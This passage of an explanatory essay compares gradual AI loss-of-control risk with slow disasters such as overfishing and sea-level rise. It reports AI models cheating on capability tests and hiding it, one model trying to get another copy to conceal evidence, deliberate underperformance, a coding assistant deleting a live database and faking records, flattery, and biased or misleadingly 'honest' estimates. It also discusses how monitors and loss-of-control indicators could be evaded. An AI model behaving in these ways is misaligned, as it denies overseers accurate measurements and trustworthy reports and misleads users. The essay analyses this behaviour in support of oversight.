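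| How METR treated cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compared the result to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 for the same person in boots. METR instead relied on other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, to judge that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals. This is a little like checking a suspect rain gauge against the river level, except that some of METR's evidence came from the company whose model it was testing.

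The cheating made the model look more capable, but in experiments some models have underperformed on purpose, which made them look less capable. Engineers can correct an instrument that always reads too high, but the same correction doesn't work when the error could go in either direction depending on what the system gains from the result.

GPT-5.6 Sol also concealed some of its misbehaviour, and OpenAI told METR of incidents that included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. METR still found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported these incidents, because the same monitoring would probably detect more worrying tendencies too. This is reasonable up to a point. The incidents show that the monitoring can catch some misbehaviour, but not how much better-hidden misbehaviour it may have missed.

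METR recognised this and concluded that it might become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because those models might have learned to evade detection. Suppose a developer finds 90 incidents one year and nine the next. From the count alone, the developer couldn't tell whether real incidents had fallen from 100 to ten, with monitoring catching 90% in both years, or had stayed at 100 while the share caught fell from 90% to 9%. METR thought that outsiders couldn't distinguish a fall in misbehaviour from a fall in detection by testing a model before release, since that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

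OpenAI had to approve METR's report and could have blocked conclusions based on confidential information. METR said OpenAI's review didn't change any of its conclusions, but it also said the public shouldn't rely on such an arrangement as formal oversight.

### How strong is the evidence for scheming?

Warning signs can give false alarms as well as miss real dangers. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argued that research on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, was producing claims that its methods couldn't support. They work at AISI, so this criticism came from inside the field.

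They compared it with attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. A chimpanzee called Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it. Nim's 16-sign "sentence" was a string of requests for an orange. Researchers had collected their favourite moments without asking how often such signs would occur by chance.

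Summerfield and colleagues found similar habits in studies of AI. In the well-known story of GPT-4 hiring a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lying to him about being blind, it was a researcher who suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model. In another study, models that underperformed on dangerous questions had been instructed to, which mostly shows that models follow instructions. Some shutdown experiments order a model both to finish a task at all costs and to allow itself to be switched off. Summerfield and colleagues pointed out that a model might waver in the same way between two desserts, which nobody would call an existential risk.

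The more often a test raises false alarms, the less an alarm increases the probability of a real problem. In the earlier example, with a 10% prior and a 90% detection rate, an alarm increases that probability to 67% if the test raises false alarms in 5% of harmless cases, but only to 17% if the test is loosely designed and raises them in half. Summerfield and colleagues didn't estimate the false alarm rate in AI research. Part of their complaint was that nobody could, because many studies had no proper control condition.

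The critique also objected to the term "evaluation awareness". A model that can sort transcripts into tests and real conversations may not know that someone is testing it, just as a program that can sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes doesn't know whether its own computer is indoors. The objection to the term is fair, but a test becomes unreliable whenever a system behaves differently in tests than in normal use, whatever it knows about itself. Volkswagen's software lowered cars' emissions during tests without any awareness of being tested. Two months after the critique appeared, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported evidence that AI models' behaviour does change, though only for certain models in certain kinds of test.

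METR's results are useful here even if GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't scheming. Summerfield and colleagues compared Nim's begging with "reward hacking", in which an AI system finds a shortcut to a reward. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating might be no more than that, but it still made the measurement useless. A source that adapts can make a measurement unreliable without any hidden plan, as happened when evolving programs began to play dead during a safety test.

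The sceptics can also point out that researchers know about all these behaviours because they caught them. Much of the evidence consists of models writing down what they were doing, which a competent schemer would presumably avoid. The Hugging Face attack was also discovered, though only after the agents had broken in. Summerfield and colleagues wanted better experiments because they took the risk of scheming seriously, and they didn't claim that it was impossible or even unlikely in future models. Better experiments would make both the presence and the absence of warning signs more informative.

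### Indicators that an AI system could influence

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly work at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. They borrowed a method that intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to spot preparations for an attack. Analysts list what an enemy would probably do first, such as moving troops, and then watch for those actions. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues proposed seven indicators for loss of control over AI. The first two columns below follow their descriptions, and the last is a judgement based on the evidence above.

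| Indicator | What an observer could look for | Could the AI system influence the reading? |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Missing or inconsistent reasoning, invented explanations | Easily, because the system writes the reasoning |
| Manipulation | Different behaviour towards vulnerable users | Easily, by behaving well with everyone else |
| Deception | Different outputs in tests and in real use | Partly, though records of real use would help |
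| Self-preservation | Resistance to shutdown or correction | Yes in a staged test, less in an unannounced shutdown |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Unusual network connections, permission requests or data transfers | With difficulty, if it can't alter the logs |
| Goal misgeneralisation (pursuing an unintended goal that happened to work in training) | Failure in unfamiliar situations | Only if it recognises the situation as a test |
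| Drift | Unrecorded changes to the model, gradual decline in truthfulness or safety | With difficulty for changes to its files, more easily for changes in behaviour |

A system that manipulates only a few users could pass a careful audit. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite research in which models learned to target vulnerable users, even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, while treating the others properly. An auditor who picked 50 users at random would have a 36% chance of missing all the vulnerable ones.

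Goal misgeneralisation can be much easier to expose. In one experiment, a program learned to play a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin to the middle, the program ran past it to the right-hand end. It had learned to go to the end of the level rather than to collect the coin. Because the program did nothing to disguise this mistake, the researchers only had to think of moving the coin to expose it.

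The indicators help set a warning level from 0 to 5. Level 1 means the behaviours have appeared only in research, Level 3 that several incidents in real use show a consistent pattern, and Level 5 that people can no longer correct the systems. Governments and companies could tie agreed responses to a shared scale, as water managers do with trigger points. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues took no position on the current level.

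The levels depend on what people have observed, so successful concealment keeps them low. Level 4 includes "evidence of strategic concealment", which is available only when the concealment has partly failed. The level could also rise just because AI is used more. If companies use ten times as many AI systems and the rate of incidents per system stays the same, there will be ten times as many incidents. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge some of the difficulty, saying that systems might already be in use on a large scale by Level 4 and that testing before release won't be enough without continuous monitoring afterwards.

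Some of the cases they cite as evidence also have the weaknesses that Summerfield and colleagues described. They repeat the TaskRabbit story but leave out the researcher's part in it. They also describe a coding assistant that deleted a company's live database in 2025 and then created over 4,000 fake user records. From this they infer that the assistant knew its operators would step in if they saw the error. The fake records are a serious warning about trusting data that an AI system can edit, but it is much harder to establish what the assistant "knew" from a single incident.

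The indicators also don't cover all of the danger. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect people to lose control gradually, as AI systems gain influence over the economy and people's decisions, but all seven indicators describe misbehaviour by AI systems. If every system did what its owner asked while people handed over more and more decisions, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, the warning level might not rise at all.

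Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) suggested focusing on factors that people decide: where a system operates, which tools and resources it can reach, and what it may do with them without asking. They preferred these to the system's own capabilities and tendencies, which researchers understand poorly. They also warned that vague definitions of loss of control could lead people to raise false alarms about minor events and miss early signs of major ones.

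A list of permissions has some of the advantages of index insurance. A hospital could count the AI systems that may change a prescription without a doctor's approval, and no system could lower that count by behaving well in a test. The count would be a crude guide to harm, since a system with wide permissions may never misuse them, but it would show gradual delegation that wouldn't appear in any incident report. The hospital would have to keep the list where its AI systems couldn't edit it.

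Stix and colleagues pointed out the less obvious risk that more advanced systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting them extra permissions. The list would still accurately show the permissions growing, but its readers might see no reason to object.

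## Can the source of harm change what people see?

An accurate list of an AI system's permissions helps only if readers think the permissions matter. People often fail to worry about slow disasters such as droughts, even though droughts don't influence what anyone believes. But AI systems talk with hundreds of millions of people every week and might change what they believe about AI.

### How people misjudge slow change unaided

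The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly used the term "shifting baseline syndrome" for a common mistake, in which each generation treats the state of nature it first knew as normal and measures decline from there. If a fish stock shrinks by 2% a year, someone who fishes for 30 years sees it fall by 45%. After three such careers in a row, the stock has fallen by 84%, but no one has seen a loss of more than 45%.

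*Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* describes this pattern in the Brazilian fishing town of Arraial do Cabo. Among older fishers who haul nets in from the beach, 73% recognised that overfishing had depleted one species of shark. Beginners thought the shark was naturally rare there. Young spear fishers did not mention several snappers and groupers that older fishers knew were depleted. As the large fish disappeared, fishers switched to species they had once ignored or used as bait, so they still had something to catch.

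Part of the problem is that older people's knowledge doesn't reach younger people. *Do artisanal fishers perceive declining migratory shorebird populations?* suggests this is one reason fishers of different ages disagreed about how much their environment had deteriorated. But people sometimes do notice a slow decline. In Sainte-Marie, Madagascar, 93% of the men and all of the women interviewed for *What can be learned from fishers' perceptions for fishery management planning?* had noticed that there were fewer fish. More than half of the men could name species that had disappeared.

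Concern can also fade within a single generation. Drought planners describe a "hydro-illogical cycle", in which a drought brings awareness, then worry, then panic, until rain returns and people lose interest. The weather doesn't cause these changes deliberately, but they leave people least concerned about drought in wet years, which would be the best time to prepare for the next one.

The same mistakes could happen with AI even if no AI system encouraged them. A doctor who trains with diagnostic software may never learn to notice what colleagues used to notice without it. AI could also make matters worse by persuading people of a position, telling users what they like to hear, or being the channel through which people learn about AI. Only persuasion has to involve intent, and that intent may belong to whoever gave the system its instructions.

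### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest direct comparison of AI and expert persuaders, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Its co-authors include Christopher Summerfield, who had criticised research on scheming for claiming too much. In the first three of four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. A control group discussed a non-political topic with an AI system. The table gives each group's effect relative to the control group, in points on the scale.

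| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, lost to the AI even though they chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions practising against it and studying what it would have said in their place, but they still lost.

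The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making false claims, as the share of claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

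In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave an average of 21 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to a professional canvasser gave an average of 7 pence more.

Most of this influence didn't last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. Neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. If one adult in ten had one such conversation with AI and responded as the participants did, average opinion would differ by about 0.2 points several months later. Repeated conversations might have a larger effect, but the experiments didn't test that. The median policy conversation lasted 14 minutes, and few people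 would give a political campaign that much attention without pay.

These results show what AI can do when somebody tells it what to argue. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) came a little closer to studying what it does unprompted. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, a model made by their employer, Google DeepMind, on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants either discussed public policy, investments or health supplements with the model or read cards that argued for one side. The researchers told some versions of the model to manipulate people, for instance by appealing to fear. They gave other versions a hidden goal but told them not to deceive anyone.

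In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative tactic when the model was told to use such tactics, compared with 8.8% when it was given only the goal. The more manipulative version was no better at changing people's views on policy, though both versions generally did better than the cards. In exploratory analyses, appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change in people's views, while disparaging other groups was correlated with more. Counting manipulative phrases would therefore be a poor way to estimate an AI system's influence.

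The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health, where the version without instructions to manipulate did worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing views. Akbulut and colleagues measured these changes straight after the conversation, so they can't say how long the changes lasted. The 8.8% doesn't show that Gemini manipulates people for its own ends, because researchers gave it the hidden goal. There is still no good evidence of a model choosing to steer public opinion about AI.

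### Flattery and false confidence

A flattering AI system can mislead people without saying anything false. Suppose someone is trying to discover a hidden rule for sequences of three numbers. She thinks the rule is equally likely to be "rising even numbers" or "any rising numbers", and the second is correct. She mentions that she suspects the first, and a chatbot gives her the examples 2-4-6, 8-10-12 and 20-30-40. All three fit her guess, and they also follow the hidden rule.

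The examples look like strong evidence if she assumes the chatbot picked them at random from all the sequences that fit the rule. Under the broader rule, only about one sequence in eight would be all even, so the first example should raise her confidence in the wrong rule from 50% to 1 / (1 + 1/8), or 89%, and the third should raise it to 99.8%. Her reasoning is sound, but her assumption is wrong because the examples depended on what she already believed.

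*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) develops this argument formally and tests it with an online rule-discovery task. A popular chatbot's ordinary replies had much the same effect as evidence deliberately chosen to confirm people's guesses. They made people more confident but brought them no closer to the truth.

Flattery affects personal judgements too. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 AI models posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In every post chosen, the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the posters 51% of the time. In a live experiment, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering or a less agreeable model. Those who got the flattering model trusted it more, felt about 25% more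 in the right and were about 10% less willing to make amends.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports a more reassuring result from an experiment with a different comparison. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning. They then decided alone, consulted an ordinary chatbot or consulted one instructed to flatter them more, depending on random assignment.

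The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument that supported a participant's leaning than one that opposed it. But the gap between the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82% expected the gap to grow. The gap shrank less when the chatbot was more flattering, but even the most flattering version didn't drive people further apart than having no chatbot.

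The two results are compatible. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering AI with a less flattering one, while Conlon and Schwardmann also compared AI with no advice. Both found that more flattery pushes people towards what they already think. A biased adviser may still help overall by mentioning something a person had overlooked. The results differ on whether people want flattery, since Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. Perhaps people enjoy being told they were right in a quarrel more than being told they chose the right investment.

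Laboratory experiments can't show how often any of this happens in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* examined about 1.5 million conversations with its Claude chatbot from one week in December 2025. An AI model rated each conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The potential for distorted beliefs was severe in 0.076% of conversations, or roughly 1,100. Flattery was the most common mechanism. In some cases, Claude emphatically confirmed users' stories about secret surveillance or their claims to be prophets.

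The researchers found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and no cases where they could tell that a user's values had been distorted. They treated these rates as lower limits because people rarely come back to tell a chatbot that it misled them. At 100 million conversations a day, even the 0.076% would mean about 76,000 with severe potential.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Among conversations with user feedback, the share of such conversations also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. This might mean the problem was growing, or only that different people were leaving feedback. The study is good evidence that chatbots sometimes reinforce serious delusions, but it doesn't show that the public as a whole has a less accurate picture of the world, which would matter more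 for gradual AI failure.

Flattery can also push people's views in either direction. A system that agreed with everyone would reassure people who thought AI was safe and alarm those who thought it was dangerous. It could make people in both groups slower to notice when they were wrong.

### Learning about AI from AI

Unlike a drought, AI could affect how people see it, because they can ask a chatbot whether to trust AI, invest in it or study it. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for advice on investments, courses, careers and new businesses, without mentioning AI. The models included AI in 75% of their lists of five suggestions, usually in first place. That alone doesn't prove bias, since AI may have been a good suggestion.

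Their test with salaries is more convincing, because they could compare the answers with official US wage records. On average, the models overestimated pay by 11.0% for AI jobs and by 3.5% for closely matched jobs outside AI. Replacing an ordinary job title with an AI-related one, without changing the rest of the description, raised the estimate by about 10%, while the real difference in pay between such pairs of jobs was under 3%.

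Models can also favour the company that made them. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst and mentioned that the user might invest in a particular company. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, their own developer, than when it was OpenAI, although the choice of company shouldn't affect the answer. Claude often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely disclosed that its estimate was biased. On a question about whether today's kind of AI would lead to human-level AI, it mostly didn't disclose the bias at all. OpenAI's GPT models showed no bias towards their maker on these questions, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google.

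In a stranger example from the same study, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 how many spots all the world's giraffes have in total, and added that a good cause would receive a donation if the answer was below 40 million. The model first estimated 54 million, then revised its assumptions several times until it reached 36 million. In its reasoning, it repeatedly asserted that it was giving an honest estimate. A user who took those statements at face value would have believed the result.

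Betley and colleagues warned against ranking models by these results, because they had developed most of the tests on Claude and because a model that showed less bias might have weaker preferences rather than a weaker tendency to let them affect its answers. They also noted that the biases were often small. Neither study asked models how dangerous AI is, but both found answers about AI that leaned in a particular direction. Such a bias can arise without a plan. Enthusiastic writing about AI in the training data might be enough to cause the one that Trabelsi and colleagues found. If AI systems come to write much of what people and later models read, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, a small bias could last a long time.

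### Rival systems and independent news

Claude, GPT and Gemini answered differently about their own makers, so someone who consulted all three might notice the disagreement. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that the public versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each associated more positive words with their own name than with their rivals' names. Because each bias favors a different model, comparing answers could help expose them. The effect disappeared when the researchers used the programming interface instead of the public websites, so an inspector who tested only that interface would have missed it.

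Comparing AI systems doesn't reveal a bias they all share. All 11 models in Trabelsi and colleagues' study overestimated pay for AI jobs by more than they overestimated pay for other jobs. Someone who asked all 11 might reasonably take their agreement as confirmation.

So far, competition hasn't made flattery steadily worse. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend towards more flattery in newer ones. Cheng and colleagues were less optimistic, because their participants trusted flattering models more and companies have an incentive to supply what users like.

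Independent journalism is a stronger safeguard because reporters can question companies and examine documents, as they did with Exxon's memos, without asking a chatbot. People other than the developers can also report AI incidents, as happened after the attack on Hugging Face.

Alarm about AI grew in 2026 while hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots. This is weak evidence against the idea that chatbots had already lulled the public into ignoring the danger, because alarm might have grown even faster without them. Much of the alarm also followed sudden events such as the Hugging Face attack, but a gradual transfer of decisions from people to machines may produce no event for journalists to report. Concern that depends on incidents could also fade during a quiet year, as concern about drought fades when it rains.

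### Warnings that still work

Warning people about flattery probably helps. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulated users talking to a chatbot. Those who suspected that it might flatter them drifted into false beliefs much less often than those who didn't, and they soon became sceptical of a chatbot that agreed with almost everything. But a flattering chatbot still generally misled them more than one that made mistakes unrelated to their views. Real people may also reason less carefully than the simulated users.

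Labeling a reply as AI-written seems to have much less effect. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a flattering reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI system, and the reply influenced both groups about equally. A useful warning would therefore have to explain how an AI system selects arguments to flatter people, and encourage them to ask for the case against their own view.

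The fisheries lesson about shifting baselines applies almost unchanged to AI. Younger fishers can learn from older people and old catch records what the sea used to contain. Hospitals, courts and government departments could similarly record which decisions people now make without AI, and how well they make them. Later staff could then compare their work with that record instead of with how things were when they arrived.

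So disaster agencies' advice to raise public awareness still applies to AI, although the evidence so far comes from short-lived effects and small biases, and stronger ones might change this conclusion. Unlike a flood agency, an agency that warns the public about AI would also have to check what chatbots say about its warnings, because many people will ask a chatbot whether to believe them. It could put that question to the leading chatbots, changing only the name of the company involved, as Betley and colleagues did, and publish any differences alongside the warning. It would also need people to check the answers against the original evidence, in case all the chatbots made the same mistake.

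## Is it safe to wait, learn and adjust?

People who believe a warning still have to decide how much to do right away. Flood planners often adjust in stages, with trigger points fixed in advance. London's defences against the sea are a leading example, and some AI developers have also set trigger points.

### How adaptive pathways work

Planners call this method adaptive pathways. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) combined two earlier versions of it. Planners first define success in checkable terms, such as no floods and enough fresh water for the next hundred years. They then work out the conditions under which each possible action would no longer meet that definition. A sea wall might reach that point after half a metre of sea-level rise. That could take 40 years or 60, depending on how fast the sea rises, so the wall has an approximate "sell-by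 date".

Next, the planners link the actions into routes, which Haasnoot and colleagues drew like lines on a metro map. In one invented example, the current policy fails after four years. Action B works for only about five years before the planners have to change again, while actions A and D last the full century. Action C also lasts the century, except in one scenario. A planner who finds A and D too expensive might reasonably start with C and watch for signs of that scenario.

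The finished plan lists what to do now, what to monitor, and the readings that trigger the next action. It also includes actions to take now only to keep later choices open, such as reserving land for a future dyke.

The UK government's *Evidence to support an adaptive approach to flood and coastal risk management* calls adaptive pathways the most effective tool available for dealing with uncertainty. Haasnoot and colleagues were more cautious. They tried their method on a simplified version of the Rhine delta, called the trial a first tentative test, and quoted an older remark that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method works.

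### London's flood defences

The Thames Barrier is a row of movable gates across the river in east London. The gates lie on the riverbed during ordinary tides and swing up to block a storm tide. *An adaptation pathway in action* (London Climate Change Partnership, 2021) explains that the walls upstream only have to hold back ordinary high tides, while those downstream have to be higher because they face storm tides.

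The Thames Estuary 2100 Plan, which the Environment Agency and its partners first published in 2012, sets out how to keep this system working as the sea rises. Each piece of work has to be finished before a reading reaches a set value. The values below come from the London Climate Change Partnership. An "extreme water level" is one with a 0.1% chance of occurring in any year. Heights are relative to a fixed national reference level.

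| Reading | Work to finish first |
|---|---|
| Extreme water level at Southend passes 5.24 m | Raise downstream walls by 0.3 or 0.6 m |
| Barrier closes 50 times a year on average | Raise upstream walls by 0.5 m |
| Extreme water level at the barrier passes 6.5 m | Improve or replace the barrier, and raise downstream walls by another 1 to 1.5 m |
| Closures reach 50 a year again | Raise upstream walls by another 0.5 m |

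If the barrier is shut too often, engineers can't maintain it properly, and it might then fail in a storm. Higher upstream walls let them leave it open on more tides.

A major change to the defences takes an estimated 20 to 30 years, according to *Climate Change Adaptation and Risk Management Case Studies* (2024) by the German development agency GIZ. The planners therefore schedule each decision years or even decades before the indicator reading it is meant to prevent. The ten indicators they track include sea level, river flow, the condition of the walls, the number of people living on the flood plain and public attitudes to flooding. The Environment Agency checks them every five years and updates the whole plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. It released a summary of its 15-year monitoring review in August 2026.

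The first full update, in 2023, moved the deadline for raising the upstream walls from 2065 to 2050, according to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. It also moved the deadline for choosing what to do about the barrier from 2050 to 2040, so that the chosen option can be working by 2070. The downstream deadline stayed at 2040, but the agency now allows 10 to 15 years to plan that work instead of five, so planning has to begin between 2025 and 2030 rather than in 2035.

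The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a review of the first ten years of monitoring, found that the sea was rising at about the rate the original plan had assumed. The agency expected the upstream deadline to move because it had adopted a higher projection of future sea level and a higher estimate of current spring tides. It brought the barrier decision forward to leave enough time for planning and approval. Much of what the planners learned in the first decade was that their own work would take longer than they had thought, and they had time to learn this because the sea rises slowly.

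### What makes waiting safe

Waiting works on the Thames because the indicators can be trusted, there is time to build, and the options remain available. Each of these conditions could fail with AI.

An AI system may distort the indicators used to monitor it, as the evidence on testing showed. The Thames indicators aren't perfect either. The barrier closed 50 times in the year from mid-2013, but it has closed five times or fewer in most years since it opened, and by 2021 the agency had found no statistically significant increase. A plan that reacted to single years would have set off a false alarm in 2014. The agency also has some control over the number of closures, because it sometimes closes the barrier to reduce river flooding in west London, a practice it plans to phase out by 2035. But anyone who suspected the agency of manipulating the count could check the tide gauges, whereas people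 who suspect an AI developer of grading its own models generously have fewer independent measurements to check.

Options stay open on the Thames partly because the planners pay to keep them open. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* lists seven options for the end of the century, and the agency has promised to keep all of them available until it decides. But the planners advise against raising the upstream walls by more than a metre in total, and Reeder and Ranger write in *How do you adapt in an uncertain world?* that protecting London in its current form would become difficult at 5 metres of sea-level rise.

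Waiting to restrict AI can make it harder to restrict later, because companies keep adopting it and people who have come to depend on a system can't easily do without it. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to copy can't recall the copies. Someone who wants to keep options open might therefore prefer to delay some uses of AI rather than delay safeguards.

### What waiting costs

Suppose a harm has a probability of 0.2 and would cause a loss of 100. Acting now prevents it but causes a loss of 10. Doing nothing causes an average loss of 20, so acting now is worthwhile, even though the harm would not have happened four times out of five. Someone who can wait for a perfectly reliable sign, and then act just as effectively, loses the 10 only when action is needed, so their average loss is 2 instead of 10.

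But suppose the sign appears in only 60% of harmful cases, and the late remedy works only 70% of the time. When the sign appears, the remedy costs 10 and a 30% chance of the full harm remains, which adds up to 40. When no sign appears, the loss is 100. Waiting now costs

0.2 × (0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 100) = 12.8,

which is more than acting now. In general, if the sign appears in a share *s* of harmful cases and the late remedy works with probability *r*, waiting costs

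0.2 × (100 − *s* × (100*r* − 10)).

| Sign appears in | Remedy always works | Remedy works 70% of the time | Remedy works 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of harmful cases | 2.0 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| 80% | 5.6 | 10.4 | 13.6 |
| 60% | 9.2 | 12.8 | 15.2 |
| 40% | 12.8 | 15.2 | 16.8 |

If the late remedy always works, waiting is better than acting now when the warning sign appears in more than about 56% of harmful cases. If the remedy works 70% of the time, the sign has to appear in more than about 83% of them. If the remedy works less than 60% of the time, acting now is better even with a perfect sign, so better monitoring alone wouldn't be enough to justify waiting.

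False alarms weaken the case for waiting. If the sign also appeared in a quarter of harmless cases, responding to it would add 2 to every figure in the table.

The probability of harm matters at least as much. With a 60% chance of seeing the warning sign and a 70% chance that the remedy then works, acting now is better than waiting only if the probability of harm is above about 16%. At 5%, acting now would mean losing 10 to avoid an average loss of 5. Much of the disagreement about when to restrict AI may therefore be about how likely the harm is, and arguing about monitoring will not settle that.

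### Ten years of sea-level rise and two years of doubling

How well a late remedy works depends on how much changes while people prepare it. Between 1990 and 2018, the sea at Southend rose by about 3.6 mm a year. At that rate, it would rise by 3.6 cm during a ten-year building project. The Environment Agency now plans for a rise of 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100, an average of about 10 mm a year. Even at that faster rate, the sea would rise by only about 31 cm during a 30-year project, less than the 50 cm added by raising the upstream walls once.

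A quantity that doubles every four months behaves very differently.

| Time taken to respond | Rise in the sea at 3.6 mm a year | Growth with a four-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.3 mm | 19% |
| 1 year | 3.6 mm | 8-fold |
| 2 years | 7.2 mm | 64-fold |
| 10 years | 36 mm | about a billion-fold |

Hardly anything doubles 30 times in a row, so nobody should take the last figure as a forecast. But the two-year figure alone makes trigger points hard to use. If a response takes two years, people have to start it when the quantity is at a sixty-fourth of the dangerous level, or less than 2%, and sceptics could still fairly say there is little to see.

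Measurement errors also reduce the time available to adjust. METR's range for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, 5 to 40 hours, spans three doublings. Someone watching for a particular value could therefore misjudge by a year when a model reached it.

The four-month doubling comes from measurements of that kind. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the length of task AI models can complete doubles "roughly every four months". This measures task length, not harm. A model that can do a 16-hour job isn't twice as dangerous as one that can do an eight-hour job. For gradual AI failure, how fast hospitals, companies and governments hand over decisions probably matters more, and institutions change more slowly than models do. But harm could also stay low for years and then rise quickly once models could do some crucial task. Nobody has published a doubling time for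 lost human influence, so the comparison with the sea shows only how little time there might be.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was a little like the Thames plan. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each level required. If Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, it would pause. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which says the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in such a case.

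Anthropic dropped this pledge in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. The policy relies on a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, provides for outside review, and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. According to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

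Competition was part of the reason. An executive said it made no sense to make "unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A board member wrote that the new approach was more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The comparison is awkward for Anthropic, because Ulysses had himself tied to the mast when he was thinking clearly, knowing that the Sirens would make him want to change course. A promise to pause is most useful when pausing would put a company at a disadvantage, which for an AI company is when its competitors are moving fast.

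Adaptive plans are supposed to change, so Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy isn't a failure in itself. Anthropic (2026) said that more than two years of using the policy had taught it a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. If rivals would have continued anyway, a pause by one company might have done little except put a less careful company in the lead. But many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and some concluded that AI companies' safety commitments were worthless.

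The Thames planners change the dates for raising the walls but not the heights, and all the dates they moved in 2023 became earlier. Anthropic instead changed what would happen when it reached the trigger. It also issued three further versions of its policy by the end of May, according to its own list, while the Thames plan had one full update in its first 11 years. Frequent revision may be sensible for a technology that changes this quickly, but it makes it harder for outsiders to say what the company has promised.

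Riverside landowners might also want to drop their commitments. The Environment Agency maintains only 12% of the individual walls and embankments along the estuary, and other organisations and landowners maintain the rest. But in most of London, an 1879 law lets the agency repair a neglected wall and bill the owner, even if the neighbours have stopped paying for theirs. Nothing comparable bound Anthropic or its competitors to the pledge.

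### OpenAI's Critical level

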